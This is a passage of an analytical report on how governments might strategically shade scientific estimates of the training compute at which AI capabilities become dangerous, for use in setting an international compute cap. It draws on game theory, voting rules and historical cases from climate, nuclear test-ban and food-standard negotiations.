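A government can be more precise when it speaks against its own interest. If it wants a high cap, "onset is low" is believable, while "onset is high" covers more than half the range. If it wanted a low cap, the widths would be reversed. The three messages still reduce the body's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) from 2.3 orders of magnitude to 1.0.

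The two governments with tolerances of 17% and 1% prefer caps 2.06 orders of magnitude apart, so b is about 0.26. Even two informative messages would require 4b to be below 1, but here it is 1.03, so nothing the state says can convey information. The body would do best to ignore the state's report and use what it already knows to set the cap at 10^24.5 FLOP.

| Distinct messages | The preferred caps must differ by less than |
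|---|---|
| 2 | 2 orders of magnitude (100-fold) |
| 3 | 0.67 orders (4.6-fold) |
| 4 | 0.33 orders (2.2-fold) |
| 5 | 0.2 orders (1.6-fold) |

These are upper limits, because there is always an equilibrium in which the state's reports carry no information and everyone ignores them. That outcome hurts the state too. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course on game theory, that when losses are quadratic, the adviser (here the state) and the decision-maker both prefer the more informative equilibrium. A government that nobody can believe would therefore gain from a way to bind itself to honest reporting.

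Better science would also help. If the standard deviation fell from 1.5 to 0.75, the same two tolerances would produce caps only 1.03 orders apart, and two messages would become credible. Good news about AI's benefits could instead reduce credibility. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, study a company whose regional manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, if a study fully revealed future demand, the manager could make five credible distinctions about local conditions after weak-demand news but none after strong-demand news. By analogy, if a panel published a very favorable forecast of AI's economic value, the leading state's reports about danger could become less believable, even though the forecast had nothing to do with danger.

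### When the limits loosen

The model leaves out much of real diplomacy. It has one adviser and one decision-maker, who deal with each other once over a single quantity. The adviser knows the quantity's true value, and both know how far their interests differ. The adviser cannot prove its claims, and the decision-maker cannot commit in advance to how it will react.

The flat prior matters less than it seems to. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) extends the analysis to a family of priors that includes the bell curve. If the treaty body's prior were a bell curve with the same centre and spread as the flat one, a second message would be possible even with the two-order gap. But the state would use it only to report a median below about 10^23 FLOP, which would happen less than 2% of the time. That warning would be valuable, but the rest of the time the body would learn almost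 nothing.

Committing to a rule in advance makes a larger difference, because, as Wolitzky points out, it makes more outcomes possible. The treaty body could agree to adopt whatever cap the informed state proposed, up to a ceiling. If the state wants a cap two orders of magnitude higher than the body does, the best ceiling is about 10^26.5 FLOP, and the body's typical error falls from 2.3 orders of magnitude to 1.7. If the gap is 0.4 orders, the error falls from 1.0 to 0.4. However, the state would get the cap it wants whenever that is below the ceiling, and a cautious government would find this hard to defend at home. With the two-order gap, it would often be accepting a cap about a hundred times higher than it liked.

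A neutral go-between could help without that concession. It would take the state's report in confidence and pass on a deliberately blurred version, so the state could not be sure how much effect a small exaggeration would have. In the two-order case, the best possible go-between would cut the typical error only to 2.0 orders.

A government that deals with others repeatedly risks its reputation if it is caught shading its estimate. This risk discourages overstating onset more than understating it, because a cap stops the training runs that would expose an understatement. Even a government caught overstating onset can blame new algorithms, unless it tied its estimate to the methods available on a fixed date.

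Checkable evidence affects shading more than reputation does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but cannot falsify it, so that silence can be revealing. Suppose everyone knows that a state wanting a high cap has tested an AI model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If the test found no dangerous capability, the state would publish the result, so if it publishes nothing, the others should suspect that the test found one.

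That reasoning holds only if others know that the test took place and trust that the evaluators tried hard. Otherwise, a government might be silent only because nobody looked for the capability. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) studies advisers who decide what to find out before they speak. A government that expected an awkward result might prefer not to run the test. A treaty that required governments to disclose results but not to run tests would encourage this.

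A treaty body with several advisers can compare their reports. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the decision-maker acts on the reports if they agree and otherwise does something that all the advisers dislike. The United States and China might each report an estimate, with a very low cap as the penalty for disagreement. But the scheme depends on the advisers knowing the same facts. Two governments that test different companies' models could honestly disagree and both incur the penalty.

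Asking easier questions is probably more practical. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants the buyer to take one of two goods and does not mind which. The seller can credibly say which is better, but not that both are excellent. Similarly, a government that wants a high cap regardless might still be believable about whether cyberattack or biological misuse becomes possible with less compute, as long as the ranking does not affect its cap. Kawamura studied decisions in which many interested parties have a say and found that yes-or-no messages work well when exaggeration is the main problem. Governments may therefore give more useful answers if they are asked whether onset is below 10^27 FLOP than if they are asked where it is.

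### Averages, medians and who gets a vote

A panel that collects several estimates also has to combine them. Suppose five states report medians of 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30, in log10 FLOP. The mean and the median of these are both 28. If the first state reports 22 instead of 26, the median stays at 28, but the mean falls to 27.2, which would lower every cap by a factor of more than six.

Under the mean, the first state could bring the result down to the 26 it wants by reporting 16. The fifth state can also distort its report. If the first state reports 22 and the fifth responds by reporting 34, the mean returns to 28, and the panel's record contains two numbers that nobody believes. Under the median, the first state cannot lower the result by reporting a lower number. It can change the result only by reporting more than 28, which moves the result further from what it wants.

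A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misstating their preference. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each voter has a favourite value and likes a result less the further it moves from that favourite in either direction. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) found that, when preferences are single-peaked, every strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats voters equally amounts to taking a median, possibly after adding fixed ballots that number fewer than the voters.

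The fixed ballots let a panel lean towards caution without giving states a reason to exaggerate. If the panel adds two fixed ballots at 24 to the five reports, the median of the seven is 27, and the first state still gains nothing by reporting 22.

*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extended the idea to whole probability curves, for cases where experts can't be paid for accuracy because the event is too distant or too catastrophic. At each level of compute, the panel takes the median of its members' probabilities that onset is at or below that level. No member can then bring the panel's probability closer to the one they want by misreporting, whichever level of compute turns out to matter for the cap.

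The drawback is that minority warnings are lost. In this example, each of the five members has a curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 around their own median, and the curves can be combined in at least three ways. The third rule in the table below, which Laraki and Varloot call the proportional-cumulative, adds fixed ballots at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% before taking the median.

| Rule | Chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches onset | The same, if the first member claims 100% | 1% point |
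|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17% | 27% | 10^23.4 FLOP |
| Median | 9% | 9% | 10^24.5 FLOP |
| Proportional-cumulative | 25% | 25% | 10^22.5 FLOP |

Only the average moves when the first member exaggerates. But the median puts the 1% point 13 times higher than the average does, so a government with a 1% tolerance would lose the benefit of the most worried member's view. Under the proportional rule, the 1% point comes from that member's curve alone, so a panel using it would have to be very sure of each person it appointed. The median looks like a reasonable default for a cap based on a 17% tolerance. For a 1% tolerance, no rule in the table is both hard to manipulate and fair to the range of opinion, so the panel would do better to publish the separate curves.

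Moulin's guarantee also concerns only the result each voter wants, which may differ from what the voter believes. If all five states believe the numbers they reported but would like the panel's figure to be one order of magnitude higher, each can add 1 to its number. The median then rises to 29, and every state has followed the rule's incentives.

The assumption of single-peaked preferences is also doubtful here. The leading state in the earlier example might like a high cap best, a low one second and a middling one least. Suppose the other four states report 26, 27, 29 and 30, so the leader's report can set the median anywhere from 27 to 29. The leader's favourite cap is 31, and reporting it would produce a median of 29. If a cap of 29 would let its rival catch up without giving the leader much room to grow, the leader might prefer 27, and would then do better by reporting 27 than by reporting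 its true favourite.

*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) defines a stricter standard, under which no group can benefit by lying together. A median can meet it when preferences are single-peaked. To bring the original result below 28, at least one state that wants 28 or more would have to report less, and that state would be worse off. In diplomacy, however, the others could compensate it with a trade concession or access to chips. If they persuade the state at 28 to say 27, the median falls to 27, and no one can tell from the reports that a deal took place.

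Whoever chooses the panel can shift the median without bribing anyone. Adding two members whose sincere estimate is 26 lowers the median from 28 to 27. Replacing the members at 29 and 30 with two such people lowers it to 26. No voting rule protects against this, because every ballot is honest. Moulin's result also applies to a single line, whereas a real panel estimates several dangers at once, along with the width of each curve. Moulin described extending the result to two dimensions as difficult.

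### Moving the estimate without disputing the number

Choosing who sits on the panel is therefore one of the most effective ways to shade the estimate. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the UN's panel of 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by several UN bodies and the International Telecommunication Union. With that many candidates, people with very different views of onset could all have deserved a place. Members serve in a personal capacity, so it would be improper for a government to instruct them, but this doesn't stop governments from influencing who is chosen. No source suggests that anyone chose the present members for their views on training compute. If a future panel's estimate decided the level of a cap, governments would be far more tempted to choose members for their views. They would have reason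 to ask candidates for their probabilities before appointing them, or to forbid anyone from asking in order to prevent such selection.

Governments can also shade the estimate by withholding evidence, which is easier than lying because almost nobody else can supply what is missing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it calls the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic". Most UN members depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. Much of the evidence about the largest models therefore comes from developers, who decide what to share with their governments, which then decide what to share with a panel. A developer that wants a high cap could shade what it tells its government, which could then pass on a misleading estimate in good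 faith.

The Global Observatory's article considers a system in which national bodies assess their own AI risks and report to the UN, as countries already do for epidemics and nuclear safety. It warns that such reports vary in quality and may arrive late or incomplete. A late report on onset compute could help a reluctant government as much as a false one, and could be much easier to explain. The article proposes instead that an outside observatory collect comparable data across countries. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which could let cleared inspectors see test results that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish.

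Outsiders may learn little about a government's own standards, as the United States shows. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models around the start of August 2026, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

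The lawsuit has not yet made the framework public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the main documents despite an agreement with the non-profit in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in a letter of 30 October and withheld every page. It withheld the seven-page framework under legal exemptions for classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and privileged internal discussion.

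The stated reasons may be the real ones, since describing how to test for dangerous abilities could help people who want to use them or evade the tests. These accounts don't connect the secrecy to a treaty or to an estimate of where dangerous capabilities begin. Whatever the reason for it, the secrecy would prevent other governments in a future negotiation from comparing what Washington tells them about danger with whatever tests or thresholds it applies at home. That comparison is one of the few ways to tell shading from honest disagreement.

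Governments can also narrow the range of dangers the panel considers. Leaving out the danger with the lowest onset raises the cap without changing the estimates for the others. If cyberattack had a median onset of 10^27 FLOP and biological misuse 10^28, both with the usual spread, leaving out cyberattack would raise the cap tenfold for a government with a 17% tolerance. The UN panel's restriction to non-military matters could have this effect, because it excludes state weapons programmes. The restriction is not a case of shading, though, because the General Assembly set it for a general scientific body, and no government has asked that body to estimate onset.

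Governments can also shade the estimate without changing its scope, by redefining "dangerous." A delegation could press for a looser or stricter reading of "substantial help" and move the estimated onset by orders of magnitude. This is almost impossible to penalize, because a scoring rule compares a prediction with an outcome, and the definition determines what counts as the outcome. Even if governments fix the definitions in advance, they may revise them later, so the panel should keep the old definition alongside any new one to show how far the change moved the curve.

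Even if the number and the definitions are settled, a delegation can still dispute how sure the panel is. A government that wants to keep building can call a "low confidence" finding too weak to justify a cap, while one that wants a strict cap can say that weak evidence calls for a larger margin. It is therefore hard to tell from an objection to the confidence wording whether a government wants a looser or a stricter cap. Governments have less opportunity to influence this wording at the two existing AI bodies than at the IPCC, because they do not approve either body's text. They would have to work through sympathetic members, comment on drafts where the body invites it, or criticize the report publicly after publication.

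Finally, a government can shade the estimate by staying out of the process that produces it. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on core tasks such as peace and security. She also objected to attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection was to the UN's role in AI, and inferring from it any view about where dangerous capabilities begin would be guesswork.

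Despite the vote, the panel includes the Americans Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. But they do not represent the US government, which could reject an estimate they helped write.

A government that cares about the estimate loses influence over it by staying out. If the state that reported 30 leaves the group of five, the median of the remaining four drops from 28 to 27.5, further from that state's view. Abstaining makes sense only if a government values being free to reject the estimate more than influencing it. For most countries abstaining would not make sense, because a panel can manage without them. The United States is the exception because it has a large share of the world's AI computing power. Without its cooperation, a panel would lack much of the best evidence, and a cap would leave most of the world's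 AI computing power uncovered.

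## What happened when governments negotiated over scientific estimates

Governments' incentives suggest how they might skew an estimate, but not how often they do. There are detailed records of governments negotiating over climate findings and nuclear tests. In those records, governments seldom forced scientists to change a number. They more often argued about how to word it, the evidence for it, or whether to act on it.

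### Eleven days over a climate summary

From 26 July to 6 August 2021, about 300 delegates met online to approve, sentence by sentence, the IPCC's summary of the physical science volume of its sixth assessment. *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Bansard, Akanle Eni-ibukun and Davenport, 2021) records who asked for what. Delegates commented on a passage, the scientists who drafted it met to propose a revision, and smaller groups worked on any remaining disputes before the plenary approved the text. The plenary worked by consensus, so one determined delegation could hold up a sentence.

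The first argument was over the draft's opening finding, "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, backed by France, the United Kingdom and others, wanted to add "unequivocally". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the change. The authors then proposed a version that included "unequivocal", and India replied that confidence differs between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the meeting, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a compromise. The approved sentence, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, reads "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". It was firmer than the draft, although it named three parts of the climate system instead of the whole.

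Saudi Arabia raised the issue of calibrated wording throughout the meeting. In its opening statement it complained about findings that lacked calibrated terms, and it later asked the authors to replace words such as "many" with numbers. When the Netherlands wanted to call greenhouse gases the "dominant" driver of warming in the lower atmosphere, Saudi Arabia objected that the word was not a calibrated term, and the authors kept "main". The chapter *Uncertainty* interprets these interventions as a way to slow the meeting and raise doubts about findings that are hard to quantify.

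Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean surface, instead of stating it as fact. The authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while, and they kept the term.

Saudi Arabia's motives are hard to judge from its individual requests, because a delegation that wanted precision could have made many of the same requests as one that wanted to obstruct the meeting. Tanzania and the United Kingdom joined Saudi Arabia in wanting a number in place of "recent". Some Saudi requests also made the text more exact. For example, the co-chairs added footnotes defining "main driver" after Norway and Saudi Arabia asked what it meant.

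The changes below show what this kind of pressure achieved:

| Draft | Request | Approved text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide is at a level "unprecedented" in at least 2 million years | Saudi Arabia called the word vague | "Higher than" at any time in that period | Wording |
| In the lowest-emissions scenario, warming is extremely likely to stay below 2°C | China, India and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the description of that scenario's emissions | Warming is extremely unlikely to exceed 2°C, with the emissions described in a footnote | Wording and prominence |
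| "Strong, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts would have certain effects | Saudi Arabia, China, India and others called this prescriptive | The same effects, attributed to named scenarios | Wording |
| Better knowledge has narrowed the range for climate sensitivity | South Africa, Germany and Ireland wanted a number | The headline gives the best estimate of 3°C | Prominence |
| Each extra half a degree worsens agricultural and ecological droughts | African and Caribbean countries, among others, wanted other kinds of drought included | Hydrological and meteorological droughts included | A finding added |

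None of these changes altered a likelihood or a range. Governments asked what climate sensitivity meant and what evidence supported the estimate, which is the finding most like an estimate of onset compute, but they did not try to change it. The authors added a definition and a footnote in response. The figure for observed warming rose from 0.69–0.95°C to 0.85–1.10°C only because the authors changed the period from 1995–2014 to 2001–2020.

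Countries that wanted more warnings in the summary got the substantive addition. Trinidad and Tobago argued that low confidence was no reason to leave out critical information. When Saudi Arabia questioned a low-confidence statement about tropical cyclones, Masson-Delmotte defended including it as normal practice where a finding might matter for policy. An AI panel could cite that precedent to justify including its own low-confidence estimates.

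The plenary record probably understates how much influence governments have. According to *Uncertainty*, authors decide beforehand which statements could get through the meeting, and leave some contentious ones out of the summary and only in the longer report, which receives less scrutiny. A government can therefore keep a finding out of the summary without objecting to it.

Governments would also find it harder to agree on onset compute. The scientists in 2021 could cite more than 14,000 publications, and nothing they wrote automatically set any country's emissions limit. If a treaty tied its cap to a panel's curve, moving the curve by a tenth of an order of magnitude would change the largest legal training run by 26%. One experienced delegate told Bansard and colleagues that the physical science summary was the easiest of the three in that cycle. The other two dealt more directly with what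 governments should do about climate change, and an estimate used to set a compute cap would likewise bear directly on policy.

### The detection threshold agreed in Geneva

In 1958 the estimate at stake was the size of the smallest underground nuclear explosion that a monitoring network could reliably tell from an earthquake. The Soviet Union wanted a quick ban on all nuclear tests, with few foreign inspectors on its territory. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower tended to support a ban, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one. Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on monitoring before diplomats met. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but gave way.

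Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe three rival plans:

| Plan | Network | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
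| Soviet | 100–110 posts | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 posts | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

The experts chose a network close to the British plan. The New Zealand Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the network's final size as 170 to 180 posts. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the experts accepted in their report that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would still look like five-kiloton explosions, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites.

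The scientists had good grounds for saying that some network would work, but much weaker grounds for the figure of five kilotons, which they extrapolated from a single explosion about a third that size. The figure also depended on a compromise between the two sides over the number of posts.

The Geneva findings lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II, and the seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier test had led scientists to expect. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records senior officials discussing the results at the end of December. A group of seismologists had concluded that the findings for five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", though they admitted their data were inadequate. James Fisk, who had led the American experts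 in Geneva, warned that further tests could move the figure up or down.

The officials decided to brief the Soviet delegation on a Monday in January and publish the results the next day, because publishing first would cast doubt on American motives. Ambassador James Wadsworth expected the delegation to be suspicious but thought it would probably accept the data.

In January 1959, the British prime minister told Parliament that new information threw doubt on the proposed network for detecting nuclear tests (Hansard, 1959). The Soviet Union refused to study the information until late that year. The Harvard Crimson's *Another Step* (1959) reported the Soviet charge that the Americans were trying to sabotage the talks, and added that the way the Americans had released the data did look deliberately misleading.

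### One set of explosions, two formulas

When the experts finally met over the data in November and December 1959, they divided along national lines. Barth, who used the verbatim records, found that they disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and even the definition of seismic magnitude. The delegations proposed different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

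Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The Soviet scientists had excluded data from the smaller explosions and readings from stations about 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the signal. The Americans considered this improper. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller explosions, differing by about half a magnitude at one kiloton. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this gap greatly affected the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans expected 25,000 a year, and the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

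The same could happen with onset compute. Two groups of experts could fit different curves to the test scores of existing models, agree closely about those models, and still disagree greatly about a training run a hundred times larger.

Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and Barth thought the Americans were genuinely concerned about the limits of detection. Hans Bethe, an outspoken American supporter of arms control, helped present a theory that weakened the case for a test ban, which held that a tester could reduce the seismic signal as much as 300-fold by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. With so little data, scientists could hold the view that suited their government without lying. Similarly, a split by nationality on an AI panel would not prove that its members had slanted their estimates.

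Both formulas turned out to be wrong. A formula that seismologists reported in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. The comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. A later formula for what became the main Soviet test site gives 4.45, which means explosions there were easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation had claimed.

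The American revision also exaggerated the number of false alarms. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number was clearly about zero. The rough 1958 estimate was probably closer to the truth than the revision.

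### Why a shared threshold was not enough

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a number. In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

American experts thought that a seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. They later learned that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site, because seismic waves lose more energy under Nevada. The same magnitude limit would have been four times stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States, and neither government knew it. A compute cap has the same weakness, since a country with better algorithms could train a much more capable model within it.

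The treaty to ban all nuclear tests failed mainly over inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to eight to ten, while Khrushchev would allow two or three. That summer the two countries and the United Kingdom banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Over the next three decades, nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

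Meanwhile, monitoring had improved faster than the negotiations had progressed. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) records that the Americans and British agreed Western stations could already detect events of about magnitude 4.75 inside the Soviet Union, although detecting an event is easier than identifying it. By the late 1960s, seismologists had the capability that the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

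The comparison with AI has limits. The experts in Geneva estimated how well instruments worked and could check their formulas by setting off an explosion of known size, whereas a panel on onset compute would estimate where the danger begins. Jackson and colleagues see a similar difficulty in borrowing risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail.

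American scientists wanted to set off more nuclear explosions to improve monitoring, but the Soviet Union feared the explosions would also help develop weapons. The governments could not agree on safeguards, and the United States postponed the explosions indefinitely. A panel trying to learn whether dangerous capabilities begin above a compute cap would likewise need training runs that the cap forbids.

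### Disputed yields under the 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised that to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls that the delegation had left the figure to the two leaders and expected something between 100 and 300.

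Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored compliance with any of the American figures. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen because it constrained the American weapons programme least and removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing larger bombs. The limit did not take effect until 1976. Until then both sides could test above it, and some American tests were two to seven times the limit. A compute cap with a delayed start would give companies a similar reason to hurry their largest training runs.

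The scientific dispute then moved from where to set the limit to whether the Soviet Union was complying with it. American analysts had to infer Soviet yields from seismic magnitudes, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. By later formulas for the two sites, a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would produce a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would indicate about 470 kilotons.

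The Carter administration introduced a correction for this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* charged that the administration did so to avoid challenging the Soviet Union over tests that had appeared to yield 300 kilotons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests were "likely" violations.

The evidence favours the correction. American scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* confirmed a large difference between the Nevada and Kazakh sites using a second kind of seismic wave. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to allow for such differences had led to false accusations of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine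 report that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group, but the other two studies also support the correction.

Once the treaty was ratified, each side would give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have helped to settle the dispute over the correction. But some American senators would not ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two countries did not exchange the data until 1988, and the Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Parties to a compute cap could avoid this problem by exchanging test results and training records when they sign, before any legislature votes.

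Each side was allowed to exceed the yield limit slightly, by accident, once or twice a year. That was reasonable because the danger did not rise sharply just above the limit. A compute cap could allow for small counting errors only if it were set well below the amount of compute at which dangerous capabilities begin.

### A food standard decided by two votes

The 2012 dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, shows what can happen when governments vote on independent experts' finished work. The governments met in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two UN agencies. An expert committee had found that people could safely consume up to one microgram of ractopamine per kilogram of body weight per day.

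The United States wanted a standard based on that figure, while the European Union and China, both of which banned the additive, opposed one. The committee had relied on an experiment with six healthy men. The EU's food safety agency reviewed the experiment in 2009 and judged it too small to establish a safe level. Some opponents also objected to giving animals drugs only to make them grow, a disagreement that residue studies could not have resolved.

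In July 2012 the Commission adopted the standard by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. It allowed 10 micrograms per kilogram of pork or beef muscle, so a person weighing 60 kilograms could eat six kilograms of meat a day and stay within the committee's limit. The negotiations left the experts' figure unchanged, but the European Union and China kept their bans. The vote still mattered because World Trade Organization rules treat Codex standards as a benchmark and can require a country with stricter rules to justify them.

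A government that loses a vote on meat can still protect its consumers by restricting imports. If it lost a vote on a compute cap, it could impose a stricter one at home, but that would not protect it from a dangerous model trained abroad.

### Government approval or independent authors

The main choice in designing such a body is when to involve governments. IPCC governments approve the wording of the summary that scientists write, which makes it awkward for them to disown it later but gives each of them a chance to obstruct it. The Codex experts finished their work before governments voted, so no government could edit the safe level, but the losing side had little reason to accept it. Geneva's was the weakest arrangement for producing a shared number, because each government sent its own scientists and nobody could decide between them.

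*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed splitting the work between two bodies. It argued that no single process could be fast, technically deep and independent while also winning the support of governments everywhere. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop, before the UN had settled the design of its AI panel.

They suggested that the UN should run a broad assessment every few years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists should report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as a permanent host, and found drawbacks in all three. The two processes would share advisers or hold joint events,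 but neither would have to wait for the other.

Pouget and colleagues also looked at two looser forms of government involvement. Governments approve the summaries of the UN-linked body on biodiversity, usually in less detail than they do for the IPCC, and the body accepts a wider range of evidence. Governments supply data to the UN committee on atomic radiation and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues thought this lighter model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids discussing the technology's economic benefits.

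Under this plan, the independent scientists would estimate onset compute. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute findings where uncertainty is great, such as the likelihoods assigned to future scenarios. They also want trusted intermediaries to collect confidential data from AI companies and give it to scientists in a usable form. An onset estimate would depend on such data more than most findings would.

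Governments have since followed only half of the plan. The *International AI Safety Report* continues as the independent assessment, though still without a permanent home. The UN then set up a second independent assessment, a panel whose findings governments do not have to approve. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this design because they feared that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute its treatment of risk and still fail to win political support.

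This may be less of a loss for onset compute than for a general assessment. Governments helped most in the climate sensitivity discussion by asking for definitions, and they could settle the definitions for an AI panel before it starts work. The scientists could then publish the curve without further approval, and the General Assembly could acknowledge it in a resolution, as it does for radiation.

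Timing is another reason for this order. If approving the curve took a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled in the meantime, a cap set for a 17% risk on the example distribution would carry a 26% risk by the time governments adopted it. Definitions and tests would become outdated more slowly, so governments could spend the year negotiating those.

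## Whether a shared estimate would make a cap easier to agree

Governments can want different caps because they disagree about where danger begins or because they accept different amounts of risk. A shared estimate removes only the first difference. Suppose one government tolerates a 1% risk and puts the median onset of danger at 10^27 FLOP, while another tolerates 17% and puts it at 10^29, both with the usual standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Their preferred caps are 10^23.5 and 10^27.6 FLOP, more than 11,000 times apart. If both accept a panel's median of 10^28, their caps are still 115 times apart.

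A shared estimate can also move governments further apart. If the cautious government thinks danger begins at 10^29 FLOP and the relaxed one thinks it begins at 10^27, both want a cap a little above 10^25.5 and could already agree on one. Persuading both that it begins at 10^28 would make the caps they want differ 115-fold. This case is probably rarer, since a country that wants to keep building has reason both to place the danger far off and to accept more risk. So a shared estimate should usually bring positions closer. But governments that agree on the right cap may still be tempted to break it, and economists have tested in the laboratory how that temptation depends on what people know about a threshold.

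### Ten students and a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of students contribute to a common pot to avoid a collective loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew how much they needed, and failed when they knew only a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. Their follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested narrower ranges to see where cooperation broke down.

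The combined results cover 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each student could use an €11 allowance to contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. A separate €20 payment ensured that no student lost money overall. The students proposed a group target, made a non-binding pledge, saw everyone else's pledges and then contributed once.

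If the threshold is 150 chips and everyone in the group gives 15, each member ends up with €12.50. If nobody gives any, each ends up €4 down. Neither figure includes the €20.

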